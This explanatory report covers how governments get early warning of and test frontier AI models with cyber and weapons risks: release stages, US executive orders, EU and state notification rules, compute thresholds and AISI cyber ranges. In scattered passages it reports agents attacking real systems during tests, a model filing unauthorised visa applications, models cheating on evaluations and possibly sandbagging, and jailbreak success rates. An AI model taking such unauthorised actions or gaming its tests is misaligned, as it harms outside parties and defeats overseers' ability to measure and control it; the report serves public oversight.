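# How governments prepare for frontier AI models that may worsen security risks

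## What a new frontier model changes for national security

Since 2023, governments have been preparing for the possibility that a new AI model will make it much easier to break into computer networks or build weapons. They focus on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer, instead of one specialised job.

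The security problem starts with how broad these models' abilities are. A developer that trains a model to write better code also gets a model that is better at finding mistakes in other people's code, whether or not anybody wanted that. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its model Claude Mythos Preview, attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning.

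### From training to release

Developers make a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of simple computing units while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between them. They store these connection strengths, called weights, in files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model. Because nobody writes the model's skills in by hand, even the developer has to test it to learn what it can do, and Bengio and colleagues note that new abilities sometimes appear unpredictably. After the first long training run, further training or more computing time for each answer can make the model more capable.

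The developer's own staff use a model first. Anthropic's staff had spent several weeks using Mythos Preview to look for software flaws before the company's announcement on 7 April 2026. Release begins when anyone outside the developer gets access. In a limited release, the developer picks the users, usually companies or agencies it trusts. In a general release, anyone can sign up or pay. In both cases the weights normally stay on servers the developer controls, so it can watch how people use the model, tighten its restrictions or switch it off. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights on the internet for anyone to download. As Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can then recall the model, users can remove its protections more easily, and misuse is harder to trace.

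Not every model passes through all of these stages. Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026, but released its successor, GLM-5.3, before publishing the weights, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

The stage matters to a government because it determines how much time remains. Defenders who can use a model before attackers have anything comparable can use the head start to find and repair weak points. That head start has been shrinking. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in July 2026 the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

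### The dangers at issue

The danger of cyberattacks has driven most of the recent preparation. Nearly all software contains flaws, and some of them let an outsider crash a machine, steal data or take control. Turning such a flaw (a vulnerability) into a working attack (an exploit) used to take expertise that few people had. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers had not known about. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and would have let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. A model that finds flaws can help defenders repair them, but it can also help attackers exploit them. Which side gains more depends a good deal on who searches first and how quickly the flaws are repaired.

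Chemical and biological weapons are a slower and less certain danger. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes an experiment in which people without expertise wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet. Making a weapon takes more than feasible instructions, and Bengio and colleagues found it hard to judge how much the need for materials and equipment still holds people back. Several developers nonetheless added protections to the models they released in 2025, because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices.

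AI agents may cause harm without a malicious user. An agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a goal, working through many steps on its own. Kyle (2025), writing in *AI Security Institute* as Britain's science secretary, took seriously the possibility that models themselves could cause harm. By autumn 2026, this had happened at the AI Security Institute (AISI) itself. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber test, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Its follow-up investigation looked at why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack. The case is awkward for governments because a test meant to measure the danger caused it.

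Safeguards limit how much of a model's capability its users can draw on. Developers train models to refuse some requests, filter out dangerous requests or answers, and check who holds an account. Equally capable models can have strong or weak safeguards. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to get around the safeguards of two models released six months apart. It also found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Developers can also vary safeguards by customer. In October 2026 Anthropic began offering vetted security professionals its most capable models with fewer of the usual blocking filters, in three tiers of access. A test of a model with its public safeguards in place therefore shows something about those safeguards, but only a test without them shows what capabilities a thief, or the user of an open-weight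 copy, would have.

### Who does the preparing

The work falls to a handful of bodies, most of which existed before anyone worried about AI models:

- AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, is a research unit in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests models and their safeguards.
- NCSC, the National Cyber Security Centre, is Britain's national technical authority on cyber security.
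- Dstl, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is the science and technology organisation of the Ministry of Defence.
- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the testing centre at NIST and American industry's main contact in government for testing.
- NSA, the National Security Agency, is the US defence department's agency for signals intelligence and the security of sensitive networks.
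- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the US civilian agency that protects federal networks and helps the operators of power, water, hospitals and the like.
- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act.

CAISSI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It got its present name after President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to call the technology "super intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). It leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and classified work is done elsewhere.

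### From safety to security, 2023 to 2025

Governments' current preparations date from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Governments at the summit declared that frontier AI poses particular risks, including misuse, loss of control and cyberattack, and they commissioned the scientific assessment that Bengio now chairs. Britain set up its institute that year as the AI Safety Institute, and its staff began testing models in November. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023, and the United States set up a counterpart to the British institute inside NIST.

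The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly. They published a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and one of OpenAI's o1 in December, both carried out before release. The companies took part voluntarily. NIST had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier companies.

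Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In February Kyle renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. He told Parliament it would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, not on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into CAISI.

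How much changed beyond the names is debatable. Kyle said the new name only described what the British team had always done, and AISI kept testing for loss of control. The American change went further because the centre also had to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by foreign governments. But voluntary testing before release continued there too, and California Insider reported that in May 2026 CAISI announced partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their new models.

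AISI reported in December 2025 that AI models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 it also tested the first model that could complete some tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience.

### Mythos Preview and the order of June 2026

Four months after those figures, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It released the model only to a group of partners for defensive use, because the company did not yet have safeguards that would reliably block the most dangerous outputs. Carvão (2026) called this a departure from how companies had previously released such models in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*.

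Anthropic made the decision itself, though it had been talking to US officials. The decision did not apply to other developers, and Anthropic warned that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to developers less committed to safety. US officials reacted quickly. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). The administration, then in a legal fight with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract, also began to draft an executive order. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) attributed the order to concern about systems like Mythos.

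Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May 2026. The draft would have let developers volunteer their most advanced models for government review for up to 90 days before release. The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying in. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, until recently the president's adviser on AI, had telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry concern that voluntary review would turn into licensing and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead. Some sources for Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said instead that the reason was that several chief executives could not attend.

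The objection to 90 days had some merit. A company that took part would release its models later than one that did not, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models within three months, which would have created a long queue at CAISI. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledged these drawbacks but still thought an order was worthwhile. They argued that without one, officials would keep getting access through informal channels, on terms settled case by case, and would have to improvise under pressure once something went wrong.

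Trump signed a revised version without ceremony on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR found only two notable changes: the review period fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary joined the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, the organisations chosen to use it before the public can, and not at public release, as O'Brien's and other news reports said. The order sets no length for the partners' early access, so the public can wait longer than a month for a model.

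Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the defence of military, intelligence and civilian government networks. It also told CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools. The Treasury was to lead NSA, CISA and willing companies in forming a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Within 60 days, by 1 August, agencies had to create a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the NSA director had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and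 choose those partners together with officials. The order states that these provisions do not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, and it directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts this approach with Biden's "top-down" regulation. But the Congressional Research Service found that some of the tasks resembled those in the order Trump had revoked. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the new policy but complained that the administration was redoing what it had "hastily dismantled".

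Under the order, only hacking ability can make a model a covered frontier model, so the review would exclude a model that was dangerous solely for its knowledge of biology, although CAISI could still test it by agreement. Developers can also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service listed this as a possible gap, along with a threshold that covers too few models and a review too short to find the danger. Although the framework is voluntary, the administration had by early July required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability.

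Preparing for a frontier model, under this order or any other arrangement, takes a series of linked steps. A government first has to learn that a dangerous model is coming, while there is still time to act. Testers then have to measure what the model can do, and someone has to decide which results are too dangerous. The findings have to reach the security and defence departments, which know how adversaries attack and will have to respond. Developers and officials choose who may use the model before the public does, and defenders use any head start to find flaws and repair systems. If a developer will not cooperate, the government can delay, restrict or withdraw the model only if the law allows it. Some harm may still occur, perhaps from an open-weight model that no one can recall, and agencies then need a response plan they have already practised.

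## How governments find out that a dangerous model is coming

A developer usually knows months ahead that it will have a new frontier model, because it has to plan the training and reserve chips. A government has to be told, or guess from the progress of earlier models. Officials get most of their information from the companies, partly under voluntary agreements and partly because the law requires it.

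### Voluntary agreements

In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Such memoranda record what both sides intend and rarely create duties that a court would enforce. The two agreements also tied model access to release, so neither company promised to tell the institute about a model while still training it.

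On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then renamed CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated the two older ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that developers had not yet released. CAISI therefore sees some models well before the public does. But the announcement sets no deadline for developers to come forward and no level of ability that would require them to, so each company decides when the government first learns of a model.

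The White House showed the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 to selected companies in August 2026 and did not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either, and it leaves out open-weight models. Companies that the White House had not invited did not know what it contained, so one of them could train a dangerous model without knowing what officials wanted to hear about.

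Companies that share information with the government also have reasons to limit what they disclose. The Congressional Research Service warned that these companies might face more probing questions about how they build and train their models, and that a government store of sensitive model details could attract attackers.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed a nonbinding accord with the White House. On 3 December 2026, company leaders and the chairs of President Trump's AI task force agreed on deadlines under the accord, including one to hire external safety auditors by the end of that month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). An auditor inside a company could see a model long before a government tester does, but this helps officials only if the auditor is allowed to share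 its findings with them.

Britain also relies on developers' goodwill. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI had tested over 30 models since November 2023, in voluntary collaboration with their developers. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) republishes his answer. AISI's first trends report gave the same figure in December, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), and Narayan repeated it in April 2026, as Parallel Parliament records. Because the published figure didn't change in those six months, it is hard to tell from it whether AISI is keeping up with new releases.

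Ministers have been reluctant to say which models those are. In January 2026 Narayan was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government gave no "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet in June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been among a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There may be good commercial grounds for the January answer, but this partial disclosure means that Parliament hears of some successes and cannot count the models that AISI missed.

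In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) described this as the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). It reportedly dropped the request in October. Britain's advance warning about American models therefore depends on the US government as well as the developers. In August, before the release, Narayan had defended voluntary testing without ruling out a law requiring it, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

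### Duties to notify and report

A legal duty needs a trigger that a company can check before anyone has tested its model. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Their rules differ more in what governments find out and when.

| Rule | Trigger (operations in training) | What the government hears, and when | Position in December 2026 |
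|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ | that a model has passed or will pass the threshold, within two weeks of the developer knowing | duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ | serious safety incidents, within 15 days; large developers' summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | in effect since 1 January 2026 |
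| New York's RAISE Act | more than 10²⁶ | safety incidents, within 72 hours | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | more than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | training that a company plans or has under way, on a continuing basis | revoked on 20 January 2025 |

The European duty can produce a warning before training is complete, because a developer can work out the size of a planned run in advance. The notice goes to the European Commission and mostly establishes that a large model exists. For an account of the dangers, the Commission relies on the code of practice, a voluntary rulebook from July 2025 that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories normally send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they put it on the market. Europe may therefore learn early that a large model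 is coming, but learn what it can do only at release. The code also gives signatories two days to report that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of its weights.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, which is too late to serve as a warning. More unusually, it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to submit summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from models that only their staff use. The summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which ordinarily handles fires, floods and earthquakes, rather than to the agencies that would have to defend federal networks.

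President Biden's 2023 order came closest to what a security agency would want. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the federal government about planned training, how they protected model weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make a model misbehave. The Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order. Executive Order 14409 did not restore the reporting requirement.

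In October 2026 the administration started to demand incident reports, after Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications in August and another in May through a public form. The department processed none of them. The White House task force then announced that AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents, and called this a national security obligation (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the directive as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers.

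The task force's statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. An incident report can still warn of a dangerous model before its release if the model misbehaves during testing and the report comes quickly. In this case, the State Department learned of the May application about five months later.

Britain makes no comparable demand. When a member of Parliament asked in March 2026 how AISI receives systematic information about AI incidents in critical infrastructure, Narayan pointed to its collaboration with developers and named no reporting system (Parallel Parliament). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents rapidly. He offered this as a starting principle for international talks, ahead of Britain's presidency of the G20 (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with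 Andy Burnham*).

### What a compute threshold catches

A rough formula gives the compute for a training run: multiply the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) by the number of tokens in the training text, and then by six. Suppose a model uses 300 billion weights per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations

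Suppose the developer has 25,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 10¹⁹ in total. The training run passes the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations after a million seconds, or about 12 days. It finishes after about 63 days without reaching the 10²⁶ threshold that California, New York and Biden's order set. If the developer then uses as much computation again on reinforcement learning, further training that rewards good answers, the total rises to 1.08 × 10²⁶. That passes every threshold in the table, leaving aside the one for biological models, which does not apply.

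The gap between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations became important on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer published data about the company's model training in a reply to OpenAI (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification by an Anthropic co-founder.

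A Claude model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would be at nine times the European threshold but below California's and New York's. It would also have been below the general threshold in Biden's order. A model below 10²⁵ would not trigger the European presumption, but the Commission can still designate it if its abilities justify doing so.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with Mythos and Fable, the models that worry security officials most, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. If they did, California's threshold still covers Anthropic's most dangerous models, but not those trained with less compute.

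The compute threshold may not keep catching dangerous models. Nesov estimated that new training methods in 2026 made each operation about three times as effective. At that rate, a developer could use 10²⁶ operations, right at the threshold, to match an older model that needed 3 × 10²⁶ and was covered by the law. Each further gain would put more dangerous models below the threshold. BackslashN concluded that the news undermines proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips.

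The size of the first long training run, called pretraining, is an even poorer guide. Kaplan compared three Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after that run. The models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of abilities, because later training had improved them by different amounts. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data, so comparisons between companies are less informative than those within one model family.

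Compute still has an advantage over any test of ability, because the developer knows the amount before training begins. Outsiders can check it roughly against the chips and electricity a company uses, and nobody has to agree first on what counts as dangerous. Compute makes sense as the trigger for a simple early notice, with the threshold set low enough to catch some harmless models too, but much less sense as a measure of danger. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the Act's threshold, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

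### Forecasting from trends

Officials can also use trends to look ahead, without waiting to hear from a particular company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated in December 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI systems could complete unaided was doubling every eight months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Length here means the time a person would need. If models can complete a one-hour task today and the trend continues, they will be able to complete a two-hour task in eight months and a four-hour task in sixteen.

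A forecast like this covers developers that have signed no agreements, including foreign ones. The AI Security Institute's measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is similarly useful. Once a closed model passes a hacking test, defenders can use that lag to estimate roughly when anyone may be able to download a comparable model.

Backtesting, which uses older data to predict results that are already known, can partly show how far to trust such forecasts. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used it to evaluate six methods. Some predicted a test score directly from training compute or release date, while others first estimated a model's general ability and then predicted the score from that. The paper forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software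 repair problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 81% in November 2025. An error of that size would hardly matter to an agency planning its budget, but it could make the predicted date for models crossing a particular threshold wrong by months.

Forecasts are less accurate when the pace of progress changes. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If cyber abilities sped up by the same factor, which METR's estimate does not establish, it would take eight months instead of sixteen for models to manage the four-hour task.

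METR also estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022 to 2025, while progress on measures of ability had not sped up to match, as Radar Digital reported. Researchers disagree about why. A trend can give a government reason to hire testers and repair networks now, but it can't show which company will build the dangerous model or in which week its staff will start using it.

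### Models that only the developer uses

A notice requirement tied to release doesn't cover the time a model spends inside the company beforehand. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's charts include internal models from August, September and November 2026 that it had not released by 5 December. The November model scored markedly higher on the company's index of abilities than Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. By 5 December, the August model had existed for more than three months, longer than the 30 days of government access that Executive Order 14409 provides for.

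At the August 2026 briefings, US officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, instead of early-stage ones. Late sharing has practical advantages. Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, as the three Sonnets with the same pretraining loss illustrate, so tests on an early version may understate what the released model can do. Developers also often add safeguards late, and testers cannot judge them until then. Early sharing would also show more secret models to more people, raising the risk of leaks, and agencies short of testers would spend time on versions that are never released.

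But a model can do harm before its release. Thieves may steal its weights, and the visa applications show that a model in testing can act on outside systems. Its developer may also use it to speed up work on the next model. AISI's letter to Burnham of 29 November 2026, which he read to MPs, described evidence that this was already happening. Early notice also gives defenders more time to make repairs. If they hear of a model's hacking ability in its first month of internal use, they may have half a year before the public release.

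Existing laws do not close the gap. A recital to the EU AI Act, part of the introductory text that guides its interpretation, suggests that the Act's duties should not apply to a model used only for internal processes if it is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of its developer's code does not clearly fit that description. SB 53's summaries of risk from internal use address the problem more directly, but they cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the year's Claude models were below that threshold.

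A government can get early notice of a model and still test it late, since the arguments for late sharing are mostly about when to hand over the model itself. A developer could report a large training run when it begins, report alarming test results as soon as it has them, and deliver the model for full testing near release. In 2024 researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed a similar scheme for dangerous abilities. Developers and other testers would report any they discovered to a government coordinator, who would pass the reports to the agencies able to prepare defences. They modelled the scheme on how security researchers privately report software flaws, so that repairs can begin before attackers learn of them.

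OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objected that limits on loss alone might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. He preferred to combine tests of a model's final abilities with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much of the company's research is done by AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic concedes that outsiders cannot currently see what happens inside AI companies, and promises to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

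METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how that could work in practice. METR had unusually deep access, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. When Prime Minister Burnham proposed placing independent experts inside the companies, Liam Byrne, an MP, raised those redactions with him. Commercial secrecy may justify keeping such evidence from the public, but an embedded evaluator will give a government early warning only if its contract lets it show officials the unredacted version.

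## How models are tested before release and where thresholds are set

Once a government has access to a new model, its testers give it tasks that resemble parts of a real attack, count how often it succeeds, and judge how dangerous those results suggest it would be outside the test. Officials then decide which results are bad enough to act on. AISI publishes many of its results and some of the mistakes it made in testing. The US government keeps its main test of hacking ability classified and has not published the threshold for it.

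### What a test consists of

Testers and the developer first decide whether the government will receive the model with its safeguards on or off, because only a test without safeguards measures everything the model can do. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra without their cyber safeguards, so the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) do not describe the models as the public uses them.

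Tests of safeguards often use jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But users can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, a user who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts may succeed less often than this because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

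The cheapest tests of ability are sets of written questions, which a computer can give to a model and mark quickly. Short practical tasks take longer to prepare but show whether the model can do something rather than only describe it. Testers also build simulated company networks and let the model attack them, to see whether it can carry out many such tasks in sequence. Trials with human volunteers measure how much a model helps people who could not do the job alone. These trials are slow and expensive, but they are the only tests that measure that effect directly.

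Testers can also look at what a model does when nobody asks it to misbehave. In several incidents in 2026, models that had only been told to complete a cyber test attacked real systems outside it. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AI Security Institute (AISI) checked whether it would do the same. AISI used other language models to simulate the computer systems, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach a real one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A model that recognised the simulation might behave differently. This is a realistic worry, because in April 2026 AISI found that an agent inside one of its closed test environments could work out the organisation's name and the identity of a human operator.

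### Tests of hacking ability

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model had completed before April 2025. However, each challenge tests only one skill, while a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines.

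AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through on its own. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

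Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the office-network parts, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

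Neither range had defenders watching for an intruder, and the model was not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI also predicted that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they no longer distinguished between the best models.

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a made-up company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no weak route planted for models to find, and it follows many of the defensive practices of a careful company. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The work took five months. AISI expected the range to stay difficult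 for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

| Range | Model | Date of results | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended, planted route) | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial equipment) | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | none |
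| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened, no planted route) | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

A fault in AISI's equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's median successful attack took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in computing. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides applying known techniques, both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

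Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI set up the range incorrectly, giving the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no passwords, but they effectively started as an intruder who already has a foothold. The test therefore shows that they can move through a hardened network and take it over, but it shows much less about whether they could get in from outside. The result is still relevant because real attackers often get a foothold first, for example by tricking an employee. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

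Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but again no security team was watching. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published by Irregular, a private company that also tests frontier models, suggests how much this might matter. The model averaged a 100% success rate in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but scored only 52% on evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If Irregular's evasion tasks resemble hiding from a real security team, companies that watch their networks closely still have an advantage that AISI's success rates don't reflect.

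The range also made the attack harder in one respect, because the models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which could have helped or hindered the models, since there were fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right for the models' technical ability, since a different set-up might have got more out of them, but they might not succeed as often against a company with a good security team.

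Scores also depend on how much computing power a tester pays for. AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at a range, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit. In separate work, AISI found that raising such limits changes how capable models appear and how fast frontier capabilities seem to advance. A foreign intelligence service with a large budget might get further with a model than a government tester with a small one.

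Models can also distort their own scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may look better at hacking than it is, so testers have to review what it did as well as count its successes. AISI has released a tool, Transect, to make this review easier. Models can also sandbag, which means they do worse than they could, and AISI has compared ten methods of detecting this.

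### What failed runs prove

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, though AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Even without those possibilities, a few failed attempts are weaker evidence than they seem that a model can't complete a task.

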